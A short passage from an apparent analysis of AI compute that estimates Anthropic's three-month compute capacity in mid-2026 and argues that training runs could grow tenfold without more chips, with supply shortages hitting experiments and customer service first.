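The disclosure also suggests that training runs can grow faster than chip supply. With 5% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, Anthropic could have performed about 4 × 10^27 operations in three months, so a model that used 10^26 took about 2% of that. Anthropic could make such a run ten times larger without more chips, using about 20% of its compute. A shortage of wafers or memory would probably limit experiments and service to customers long before it stopped anyone from training a larger model.
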